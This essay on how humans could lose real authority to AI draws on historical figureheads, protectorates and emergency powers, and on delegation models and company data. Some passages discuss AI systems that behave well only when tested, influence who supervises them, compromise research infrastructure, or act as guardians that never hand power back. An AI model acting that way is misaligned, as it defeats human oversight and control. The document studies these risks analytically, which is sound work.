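Pepin's descendants permanently replaced the Merovingians, while Japan's imperial house became a figurehead that survived the fall of every family that controlled it. Judged by its names and offices, the Japanese arrangement lasted over a thousand years, although the actual distribution of power changed many times.

A figurehead's comfort depends on the people who control the money. Emperor Go-Kashiwabara came to the throne in 1500, after civil wars had ruined the court, and waited until 1521 for his enthronement ceremony because nobody would pay for it. He was in little danger of losing the title, but nobody felt obliged to provide him with an income.

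An office that exists only in name can come back into use. Emperor Go-Daigo regained power in 1333, when warriors turned on the Hojo, but he depended on a general, Ashikaga Takauji, who drove him out of Kyoto three years later and founded a new line of shoguns. The better-known revival came in 1868. American warships had forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and the shogun's government had signed treaties that many samurai resented. Its opponents, led by men from the domains of Satsuma and Choshu, needed an authority that outranked the shogun. Every shogun had received his title from the emperor, so they could claim that the emperor was taking back his own power. The emperor was fifteen, and the winners of the civil war did most of the governing.

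So the surviving title was useful mainly to whichever group captured it. If humans became figureheads over AI systems, their formal authority might likewise survive because rival systems needed human approval to justify their claims against each other. A later revival of human authority could then replace one AI system with another and leave humans no more in charge than before. AI systems could also dispense with human offices if they found another basis for recognising each other's authority, as Pepin did with the Church.

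### Dictators and their viziers

A ruler might try to prevent all this by choosing his minister carefully. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that a competent vizier, or chief minister, is better at judging when betrayal would benefit him, so a ruler may be safer with a less able one. The political scientist Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

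A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. An enemy of the ruler offers the minister a reward R for joining a plot, which will succeed only if the enemy is strong. If it fails, the ruler inflicts a loss L on the minister. A minister who thinks the enemy is strong with probability q will join if

q·R > (1 − q)·L.

Suppose R and L are equal, so that a minister joins when q is above one half, and one enemy in five is strong. Suppose also that three ministers are equally greedy and equally afraid of punishment, and differ only in how well they judge an enemy's strength. The first can't tell strong enemies from weak ones, so he always puts q at 0.2 and stays loyal. The second judges correctly 70 per cent of the time. He also stays loyal, because when an enemy looks strong to him, the chance that he is right is only about 37 per cent. The third judges correctly 90 per cent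 of the time, which raises that chance to about 69 per cent, and he joins. With these numbers, a minister needs to be more than 80 per cent accurate before he will join an enemy who looks strong.

Harsher punishment helps less than the ruler might hope. If L is four times R, the accuracy at which the minister switches rises from 80 to about 94 per cent. A minister with perfect judgement would ignore the punishment, since he would never join a plot that was going to fail.

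In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists calls their work a "toy model", good for illustrating an idea but poor at precise forecasts. The model also fits Pepin imperfectly, because he took the throne himself instead of helping someone else take it. Gehlbach and two co-authors are working on a model in which the minister can try to become the ruler.

In a later model, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a dictator but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore favors loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions, and nobody can stop him.

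The Merovingian kings largely lost the power to choose their mayors once the office became hereditary. In Kamakura Japan, the Hojo regents even chose their own rulers, picking children as shoguns and removing them when they grew up. An AI system that advised on appointments could similarly influence which humans supervised it.

### When the less able servant is not an option

Competition can also force a ruler to rely on an able servant, which is the guardianship dilemma with one servant in place of a strong army. A company or government that used only weaker AI systems because they were easier to control could fall behind rivals that used the strongest available. It could avoid this only if its rivals accepted the same limit or the difference in ability hardly mattered.

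With an able servant, the ruler has to change the other terms in the formula. Punishment doesn't deter a servant with very good judgement, and it may mean nothing to an AI that doesn't mind being switched off. Lowering R, the servant's gain from betrayal, is more promising. A servant who gains nothing from betrayal has no reason to join a plot, however well he can judge it, and alignment is an attempt to build an AI of that kind. But it is hard to check whether alignment has worked, because an AI that wanted power and could tell a test from a real opportunity would behave well in every test, just as the able minister refuses to join any weak enemy's plot.

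The ruler can also try to make real opportunities rare by dividing power among several servants. The Franks had this protection for a time, though they hadn't planned it. Grimoald failed because another kingdom, with its own nobles and its own king, Clovis II, could punish him. By Pepin's time, his family had defeated its rivals, and nobody was left who could punish him the same way.

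## Handing decisions to AI systems

An AI system could come to make most of an organisation's decisions while carrying out every instruction it receives. It would need more knowledge than the people it worked for, but this could happen without those people doing anything foolish. Pepin, by contrast, had to shut his king in a monastery to take the throne, and the Hojo regents had to send shoguns back to Kyoto when the shoguns grew up in order to keep power.

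### Real authority without disobedience

Suppose a hospital manager uses an AI system to plan operations. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she would be the principal and the system her agent. She learns enough to judge the options in 80 per cent of cases (E = 0.8), and the system does so in 50 per cent (e = 0.5). The system in effect decides the cases that it can judge and she cannot, which make up (1 − E)·e = 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of the total. A few years later the hospital has grown and the system has improved, so she can judge only 10 per cent of cases (E = 0.1) and the system can judge 95 per cent (e = 0.95). The system now in effect decides 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of cases, although the manager can still overrule it whenever she likes and it has never disobeyed her.

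Most of the shift comes from the change in the manager's figure. If the system had improved to 0.95 while she stayed at 0.8, its share would have risen to only 0.19.

But in the model, she might not keep up, for several reasons. Checking is less worthwhile when the agent is more competent, as in the earlier example of the boss and her subordinate. Overload also discourages checking, because attending to one subordinate makes it harder to attend to the next. And when a decision loses value with every day of delay, the boss investigates only briefly, or approves without looking if she trusts the subordinate enough.

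The subordinate can also influence how much his boss learns, by sharing or withholding information. Let β, between 0 and 1, be the share of his benefit he can still expect when she picks her favourite project. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains from making her investigation easier only if β is greater than e, the probability that he is informed. A subordinate who is informed half the time will help her if β is above 0.5, but one informed 95 per cent of the time will help only if β is above 0.95. If an AI system had its own stake in the outcome, then the more competent it became, the better aligned it would have to be before it willingly helped people check its work.

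### Approving what one cannot check

In the model, a boss who can't judge a proposal should still approve it whenever α, which measures how far her interests agree with the proposer's, is above zero.

This result assumes that the subordinate's favourite never harms her. Aghion and Tirole relax the assumption when they discuss reputation, and a simple extension shows what changes. Suppose a proposal is worth B to the boss with probability α and otherwise costs her L. She should approve it unchecked only if

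α·B > (1 − α)·L.

With α at 0.95, she should approve if the harm from a bad proposal would be ten times the benefit of a good one, but refuse if it would be a hundred times the benefit. Approving proposals without checking them may therefore be sensible for a hospital's staff rota but reckless for a missile launch, even if the AI is equally trustworthy in both. However, a boss who doesn't understand a proposal may not know how large L is.

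If a subordinate can prove facts about a project, and not merely assert them, his superior can refuse to approve the project until he has ruled out the most harmful options. Similarly, a regulator that could not follow an AI system's design for a power station could still demand proof that the reactor shuts down safely. Formal authority therefore keeps some of its value, as long as people can understand the proof.

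Aghion and Tirole build on the German sociologist Max Weber, who observed that officials do not own the offices and equipment they work with, yet may have substantial control over the bureaucracy. In *Economy and Society*, Weber likened a political master facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts, whether the master was a monarch, a parliament or a whole people. Officials could increase their advantage by keeping what they knew secret. He also thought a fully developed bureaucracy was very hard to dismantle and would work for a conqueror much as it had for the previous government.

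Unlike AI systems, human officials live under the laws they draft, which helps the ministers they serve. A suspicious minister can also hire another expert of similar ability to check their work. If AI systems became far better than any human expert, that second opinion would have to come from another AI.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem from a single boss to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system tried to seize power.

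Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that systems such as the economy and the state serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. Slave economies also depended entirely on human labour, yet they treated the labourers terribly. The researchers accept that past societies did abhorrent things, but argue that dependence on people still set a limit, because a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The mamluks' need for peasants' taxes set such a limit, but it guaranteed the peasants little beyond survival.

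AI could remove most people's main source of income, which is their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, they would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what households want. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would also lose business to firms that didn't.

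People can have an income without working. They could own shares in AI companies or live on a public income funded by taxes on those companies. Kulveit and colleagues agree that this might keep people rich, but still expect humans to make a shrinking share of economic decisions. A shareholder who lets one AI choose her investments and another run the companies keeps only formal authority over her capital. A public income lasts only as long as the government keeps paying it.

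Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and could use AI to influence what they think and do. But democracies already look after many people whose labour they don't need. Pensioners vote and often fare well in government budgets, and Norway has remained a democracy while earning huge sums from oil. These examples are only partly reassuring, because Norway still needs soldiers, police officers and tax inspectors, who can refuse orders. No country has automated those jobs, so nobody knows how much power voters would have if one did.

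The cultural premise is that AI would replace people as artists and even as companions, leaving humans with less influence over which ideas spread. The best objection is that the audience would still be human, and a song that nobody likes won't become popular whoever wrote it. This is persuasive if people's immediate choices match what they would want on reflection. If they don't, AI systems competing for attention could become very good at giving people what they choose in the moment.

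In this argument, the three systems affect one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, win looser rules and so earn even more. These links could also work in people's favour, since voters could tax AI profits early and use the money to keep people involved. Much depends on whether voters act while companies and governments still need them.

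*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI would keep progressing uninterrupted while people gradually lost power. Building AI takes chip factories, power grids and political permission, and a society in which millions of people were losing their livelihoods might not reliably provide them. Unrest could therefore slow the process, although a halt caused by social breakdown would not be a good outcome for people.

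### Could AI advisers keep people in charge?

Perhaps the most hopeful reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that aligned AI could strengthen human control. A citizen's own AI adviser could read a thousand-page bill overnight, explain who would gain from it and point out misleading claims in the campaign for it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such an adviser raises E by making it easier to learn. If an adviser raised the hospital manager's E from 0.1 to 0.6, the planning system's share of decisions would fall from 0.855 to 0.38.

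Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, since institutions would still have reasons to replace people. This is a fair objection to treating alignment as a complete solution, but it doesn't show that advisers would be useless, because voters with good advisers might notice the problem earlier and agree on a response.

The hospital calculation also assumes that the adviser is right and independent of the planning system. If the two were copies of one model, they might miss the same problems, and the manager would feel informed when she wasn't. She could investigate a random sample of cases herself and compare her conclusions with the adviser's, but only if she still had the skill to do it.

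### What people hand over to a chatbot

The largest study of how people defer to AI in everyday life comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

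A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of these risks. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a rather lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. About 1 in 2,500 showed severe reliance on the chatbot, meaning that the user seemed unable to function without it. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (roughly 8 per cent) than in those about software development (under 1 per cent). Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot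 with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 involving severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Some users asked Claude for complete messages to a partner or relative and apparently sent them word for word. A few came back to say that the message "wasn't me". These users kept formal authority because only they could send the message, but Claude had real authority over what it said. Anthropic's summary stresses that Claude did not push these users into it. They asked to be told what to do, and Claude complied.

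Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgements or sent messages that were not true to them, but users who acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations favourably. This gives some support to the worry about culture, because a company that trained its AI on immediate approval could reward answers that people later regret.

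Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in who gives ratings. The main sample covers a single week of one company's consumer conversations, each assessed separately, so it can't show whether someone who asked for a script in December still wrote their own messages in June, or how far companies and governments defer to AI. Sharma and colleagues also note that deference is not harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors.

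### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

A person can overrule an AI sensibly only if they can still do some of its work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors who regularly used AI performed differently without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that the study took place at four centres in Poland that began using AI to detect growths in late 2021.

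Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients who had colonoscopies without AI, either in the three months before their centres introduced it or in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a model that included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times what they had been before.

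The study was observational, so something else may have changed when the AI was introduced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Other research suggests that using AI may not erode skills. An editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a reassuring signal.

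The Polish doctors kept full authority over every examination and could ignore anything the AI flagged. But if the decline was real, they had become less able to notice what the AI missed, which is a fall in E in Aghion and Tirole's model. Three months is too short to tell whether the decline would have continued or whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

### Delegation inside AI companies

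AI companies hand over more of their own work to AI than most organisations do, and they have started to publish figures about it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

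Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings. A model might overrate its own contribution, or rate old and new records differently because the way people describe their work has changed. The scale also measures who does the work, which may differ from who decides. A researcher who picks the question, reads the results closely and often has Claude try again has more authority than one who approves whatever Claude produces, but the work of both could be rated AL4.

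Anthropic's monitoring figures give a better idea of how much people can check. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. This is overload in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and Anthropic has responded by delegating most of the checking to machines too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* likewise describes human review as now the bottleneck in the company's programming.

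OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides evidence that people remain necessary. It reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were running 3.1 working days' worth of AI agents for every day of human work. Yet over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Staff still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

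A researcher might step in because the agent is stuck on a broken file, which shows only that it needs help, or because she thinks the question it is pursuing is pointless, which shows her using authority over what it does. Interventions could also become rarer either because the agents improved or because the researchers stopped looking. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

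Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would also track whether human oversight keeps pace. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators could examine how often supervisors reject Claude's work and whether they understand the work they approve.

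### Reliance and dependence

Reliance on AI is reversible while people could still take the work back with manageable difficulty. It becomes dependence when taking the work back would be so hard that they would put up with serious mistakes first.

Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who lets her subordinate act without prior approval but can stop him later at a cost c. She does so only when correcting him is worth more than c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his mistakes cost her between 1 and 10. If c is 2, she will correct nearly all the serious ones. If c rises to 8, she will correct only the worst. If it rises to 12, she will never step in, even though she still has the right to stop him and may know that he is wrong.

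Losing a skill can add to this burden, but it doesn't always. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when sailors who have GPS lose the ability to navigate by the stars, since the sailors can still go where they want. That seems right as long as GPS works and nobody can use it to pressure them. A skill matters more if people need it to notice the AI's errors or to manage while the AI is off, as the Polish doctors might.

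Institutions are harder to replace than one person's skill, because a profession needs teachers, entry-level jobs and people willing to spend years in training. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to take over, even before it does. A hospital that stopped training radiologists would notice little for years while its existing ones kept working, but once they retired, it would have nobody to teach their replacements. In a small example from OpenAI's report, several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell as researchers turned to AI agents, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI could easily restart the sessions while people who know how to run them still work there.

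In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. In August, it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the work OpenAI analysed. Other models used about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed.

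The company could therefore stop using its most capable model at short notice, which is good evidence that it could reverse its reliance on that model. But it could do so with little loss partly because other AI models were ready to use the spare computing power, and it did not have to work without AI altogether.

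## Korea from Japanese protectorate to annexation

A protectorate is a state that gives some of its powers, usually control of foreign affairs, to a stronger state in return for protection. This resembles a guardian arrangement because the protector holds power over the weaker state for a stated purpose. Japan guaranteed Korea's independence in February 1904, took over its government through a series of signed agreements, and annexed the country in August 1910.

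### Advice that Korea had to take

Korea lay between Japan, China and Russia, and its rulers had tried to use China and Russia to counterbalance Japan. Japan defeated China in 1895 and went to war with Russia in February 1904. Korea had declared itself neutral, but Japanese troops entered Seoul.

Two weeks later Korea's acting foreign minister signed a protocol, printed in "The World and Japan" Database's *Protocol between Japan and Korea, 1904* (1904). Japan guaranteed Korea's independence and the safety of its imperial house, with the stated purpose of lasting friendship and peace in the Far East. In return, Korea would adopt Japanese advice on administration and let Japanese troops occupy strategic places. Korea also agreed not to make any agreement with a third country that conflicted with the protocol unless Japan consented, so it could no longer look for a different protector. Japanese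 forces also seized Yi Yong-ik, a leading official they considered pro-Russian.

In August 1904 Korea accepted a Japanese financial adviser and a foreign diplomatic adviser chosen by Japan, and agreed to consult Tokyo before signing treaties or granting concessions to foreigners. Japan told the United States that this would prevent reckless deals, such as an earlier Russian lease at the port of Yongampo. The *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1904* (University of Tokyo, 1904) only required ministers to hear the advisers before acting. But a government that has to discuss all its finances with an adviser can't secretly pay for an army or a diplomatic mission. In April 1905 Japan also took over the post, telegraph and telephones.

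### Losing the right to speak abroad

Japan took control of Korea's foreign relations in November 1905, after defeating Russia. Ito Hirobumi, a former Japanese prime minister, went to Seoul to obtain Korea's agreement. The Korean ministers all opposed it at first, but five gave way under threat. A Japanese resident-general then took charge of Korea's diplomacy from Seoul.

In its declaration to the other powers, reproduced by the US State Department (1905), Japan blamed Korea's "unwise and improvident action" abroad and argued that advice alone had not been enough. The protectorate agreement was to last "until the moment arrives when it is recognized that Korea has attained national strength". It did not specify who would decide when that moment had come, so the decision was left to Japan in practice.

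*Japan's Colonization of Korea in Light of International Law* argues that the agreement was void because Ito and the Japanese army had threatened the individuals who represented Korea. The law of the time tolerated force against a state far more readily than threats against the people signing for it. But the legal objection could only have an effect if a government was willing to act on it. Emperor Kojong appealed to Washington within days and got no help. Britain had already accepted Japan's dominant position in Korea when the two countries renewed their alliance in August, and Russia had done so in the peace treaty of September. Japan also promised to respect the powers' existing treaties and commercial interests, so they lost little by accepting its position.

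In 1907 Kojong secretly sent three envoys to the international peace conference at The Hague to challenge the agreement of 1905. The conference would not admit them, because that agreement had given Japan control of Korea's foreign affairs.

Japan forced Kojong to abdicate in favour of his son Sunjong. Press cables in Papers Past's *Korea* reported that three Japanese warships had landed men bound for Seoul, and that Korea signed a new convention after considerable opposition at court. The convention's stated aims were Korea's development and its people's welfare. It gave the resident-general a veto over laws, important administrative measures and senior appointments. Korea also had to appoint the Japanese officials he recommended and could not hire any other foreigner without his consent.

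Japan dissolved most of what remained of the Korean army at the same time. Soldiers in Seoul fought back on 1 August, and many survivors joined guerrilla bands in the countryside. Koreans could still resist, but no longer through a state army. Lone (1991), in *The Japanese Annexation of Korea 1910*, cites figures for 1908 of 11,562 insurgents killed and 1,417 captured.

### Courts, police and the name of the country

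In July 1909 Japan obtained control of Korea's courts and prisons, effective from November. It told the treaty powers that the reforms would guarantee good justice and would not affect their own jurisdiction in Korea. The Hongkong Weekly Press (1909) thought the changes were probably good for the country, but that Japan had deeply offended Koreans by the way it imposed them, because Koreans had believed Ito had come only to say farewell to the emperor. It also described the Korean cabinet as figureheads. Japan took over the police in June 1910.

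In the treaty of 22 August, Sunjong made a "complete and permanent cession" of sovereignty. He and his family kept their titles and honours, so Japan still kept part of its 1904 promise to the imperial house after abandoning its guarantee of independence. In "The World and Japan" Database's *Declarations as to the Annexation of Korea to the Empire of Japan* (1910), Japan said that more than four years of reform had failed to secure public order, and that "a spirit of suspicion and misgiving" dominated the peninsula. Much of that disorder followed from Japan's decision to disband the Korean army.

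The same declaration promised to keep existing tariffs for foreign merchants for ten years. Russia's foreign minister, Izvolsky, had warned against annexation, but Russia did nothing to stop it. Izvolsky told a British diplomat that whenever he raised the subject, the Japanese envoy took on "a bulldog expression".

### Did Japan intend annexation from the start?

Japan may have always intended to annex Korea and done so in steps to avoid alarming other powers. Or it may have wanted control at little expense, and taken more each time partial control failed. Public statements can't show which explanation is right, because a protector would promise restraint in either case. Private decisions to annex Korea, made before the problems that supposedly led to annexation, would support the first explanation. Signs that Japan made real sacrifices to make the protectorate work would support the second.

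The evidence is mixed on whether Japan intended to annex Korea from the start. In May 1904, three months after guaranteeing Korea's independence, the Japanese cabinet resolved to secure real power over the country's political and military affairs. It therefore decided on control before the advisers had arrived, let alone failed. But that decision did not necessarily mean annexation. Babicz's *Race, Civilization, and National Security* contrasts the Korean memory of an unstoppable advance with a more uncertain record in Japan. As late as 1890, the prime minister, Yamagata Aritomo, considered Korea vital to Japan's defence but wanted it to be neutral, with Japan and China jointly guaranteeing its neutrality.

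Lone argues that Japan first copied Britain's discreet control of Egypt, which kept a local ruler and cost less than open conquest. His 1989 thesis, *General Katsura Tarō and the Japanese Empire in East Asia, 1874-1913*, dates the final decision on Korea to 1909. Ito said in September 1908 that the spirit of the protectorate would not change under any resident-general, but this is weak evidence of his intentions because his audience included Koreans he needed to reassure. He also told a British diplomat he had warned Tokyo that annexation would turn even the Ilchinhoe, a friendly Korean party, against Japan. The best evidence that Ito really disagreed with Japanese supporters of annexation is that they attacked him for his policy, one of them for two hours in parliament.

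Lone cites the historian Moriyama Shigenori as saying that Japan's leaders saw annexation as "an extreme goal", which makes it sound like a last resort. But the Japanese phrase can also mean "ultimate goal", which would mean annexation was the aim all along.

In July 1909 the cabinet approved annexation at a suitable time. The agreement on courts and prisons followed within days, so it was probably preparation for annexation rather than another attempt to make the protectorate work. A Korean assassinated Ito that October, so his death can't have caused the decision. The second explanation fits 1907 best, when Kojong's appeal to The Hague led Japan to take over internal government and the loss of Korea's army then intensified a guerrilla war. Duus's *The Abacus and the Sword* (1995), a standard history of the period, argues that Japan's leaders tried to build a stable group of Korean collaborators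 and took full control when this failed.

Japan probably intended to dominate Korea from 1904 but did not settle on annexation until about five years later. The distinction made little practical difference to Korea, because by 1909 it had lost nearly every means of refusing annexation. A protector that wants only limited control can still end up taking full control if it treats resistance as a reason to take more.

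### Fifty-five years in Awadh

The same process can take much longer. Awadh was a wealthy state in northern India, and the East India Company, a British trading company that had become a territorial power, already had troops there. In 1801 the Company made Awadh's ruler, the nawab, cut his own army and cede about half his territory to pay for the Company's troops. It guaranteed him the rest, and in return he promised to govern well and follow the advice of the Company's officers.

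In 1856 the East India Company annexed Awadh on the grounds that its rulers had broken their promise to govern well. The last king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign away his government, but he disarmed his troops instead of fighting. The following year Awadh became a centre of the great rebellion, which the British crushed.

British officials had plenty of evidence of misrule, but the protectorate may have helped to cause it. Thomas Munro, a Company administrator, argued in 1817 that a bad Indian ruler normally had to fear a palace coup or a revolt, but that British troops kept him on the throne, so he could neglect his subjects without that fear. Awadh's survival for fifty-five years does not show that the arrangement was safe, because its ruler had given up most of his army at the beginning.

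### How Tunisia and Morocco left

France made Tunisia a protectorate in 1881 and Morocco in 1912. Both became independent in March 1956. Their rulers had kept their thrones under French control, and each country had remained a separate legal entity, so a nationalist movement could demand that France return power to it.

The Moroccan sultan's only real way to refuse French decrees was to withhold his signature, and Mohammed V began to do so. France deposed him in 1953 and put a relative on the throne, much as Japan had replaced Kojong, but this time the removal made the ruler a national hero. Strikes, riots and armed attacks followed, and France brought him back in November 1955. In Tunisia, a nationalist party with strong trade-union support could organise strikes, and guerrillas fought the French from 1952. France conceded self-government first, then independence.

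France also had reasons to give way that had nothing to do with either country's constitution. It had lost a war in Indochina in 1954, and it needed soldiers to fight a revolt in Algeria. Algeria, which France had annexed and whose northern part it governed as French territory, became independent only in 1962, after a war of nearly eight years. But its roughly one million European settlers, far more than in either protectorate, also made France reluctant to leave, so annexation can't fully explain why France held on longer there.

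Keeping a monarch did not by itself prevent annexation. Korea had an emperor until the day it was annexed, and Awadh had a king. Mohammed V's refusal to sign mattered because millions of Moroccans would support him, and because France was no longer willing to do what it would take to suppress them.

### How often states disappear

In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, Korea died in 1905, while it still had an emperor, a cabinet and an army. Tunisia and Morocco also died when they became protectorates, and came back to life in 1956.

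By her count, about a third of the states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000 died, and roughly three-quarters of those deaths were violent. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially vulnerable. Each rival might prefer the buffer to stay independent, but neither could trust the other to leave it alone. Korea was such a buffer between Japan and Russia.

After 1945, violent state death became very rare. Fazal attributes much of this to a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to support. The norm protects a state's existence better than its freedom to choose its government, since powerful states still intervened but tended to replace a government instead of abolishing the country. Korea had no such norm to appeal to in 1907, whereas Morocco and Tunisia could later take their case to the United Nations.

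### What a protected party must keep

A weaker party that wants to leave its protector needs communications that the protector does not control and outsiders with a reason to help. Korea lost its communications and its diplomats in 1905, two years before its appeal to The Hague, and the powers that could have supported it settled for secure trade. Rival AI systems might similarly accept one system's control over humans if that control did not threaten their own interests.

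The protected party must also be able to govern itself as soon as it leaves the arrangement. If Japan had withdrawn in 1909, Korea would have had to rebuild its army and diplomatic service and replace Japanese officials throughout the government. People who had come to depend on a guardian AI would face the same difficulty.

Someone other than the protector must judge whether protection is still needed. Japan decided whether Korea had become strong enough, and the East India Company decided whether Awadh was well governed. A guardian AI with sole authority to assess human readiness could keep postponing its departure, and its assessments might be honest if people had lost skills under its care.

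Even these safeguards would be of limited use unless the protected party could force the protector to commit substantial resources to staying. France left Morocco and Tunisia when it needed its soldiers elsewhere. A superintelligence that could control people without taking resources from anything else it wanted would not face that pressure.

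## Emergency powers that became permanent

Japan promised to end its protectorate over Korea once Korea was strong enough, but never had to name a date. A guardian arrangement with a fixed end might avoid that problem. States have long experience with temporary power, because many constitutions grant extra powers in an emergency on condition that the holder gives them up afterwards. Roman dictators mostly kept to this condition for about three centuries, while Egyptian governments kept an emergency law in force almost continuously from 1967 to 2012.

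### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls, elected each year, governed the Roman Republic. In a crisis, one of them could appoint a dictator, who outranked every other official until he had dealt with the emergency. In *Dictator*, the historian Mark Wilson counts at least 85 uses of the office, against threats ranging from invaders and conspirators to the anger of the gods.

A consul appointed the Roman dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator received one stated task, and custom required him to resign as soon as he finished it. The other officials stayed in office under him, and he needed the Senate's permission to draw on the treasury. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius Capitolinus became dictator to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, which was meant to protect against pestilence. He started raising troops for a war instead, but had to resign before he could fight it, and faced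 prosecution the next year.

Many accounts say that Roman dictators could serve for at most six months. This is uncertain, because some seem to have served longer, and the historian Livy describes one who objected that a six-month limit was new. When a dictator left office may have depended more on finishing his task than on a fixed term.

These rules were easier to keep while a dictator led citizens who wanted to go home to their farms, and while he expected to live afterwards among rivals who would hold office after him. Many of the 85 uses also gave an ambitious man little opportunity to seize the state. During the first two wars against Carthage, for example, the Romans appointed twenty dictators just to hold elections while the consuls were away. The evidence for the earliest dictators is also poor, because Romans began writing their history only when no one alive could remember the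 military dictatorship.

The Romans stopped appointing dictators at the end of the third century BC. Their wars had become longer and more distant, and they let generals keep their commands after their year in office ended. In *The Needed Man*, Wilson (2017) argues that these commands took over the dictatorship's work but lacked its most important feature, the pressure to step down. Soldiers on long campaigns came to depend on their general for rewards, and some would follow him against Rome.

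Sulla, one such general, won a civil war and in 82 BC had an assembly make him dictator, with the task of writing laws and reorganising the state. The task was so broad that only he could say when it was finished, and the law gave him immunity for everything he had done or would do. He had a great many opponents killed. Yet he had resigned by 79 BC, although nobody could have forced him to.

Julius Caesar removed the time limit on the Roman dictatorship in stages. He was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, to hold elections, and then for about a year from 48. In 46 he received the office for ten years, and in early 44 for life. Senators murdered him that March, and Mark Antony had the dictatorship abolished. In 22 BC a delegation begged Augustus, the first emperor, to become dictator. He could refuse without losing power because he already ruled without the title.

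### Forty-five years of emergency in Egypt

Egypt's emergency law, which dates from 1958, lets the government detain people without trial, send civilians before special courts, censor the press and ban gatherings of more than five people during a state of emergency. Egypt entered a state of emergency during its war with Israel in 1967. President Sadat lifted it in May 1980. About seventeen months later, after he was assassinated in October 1981, his successors declared a new one, which lasted until 2012.

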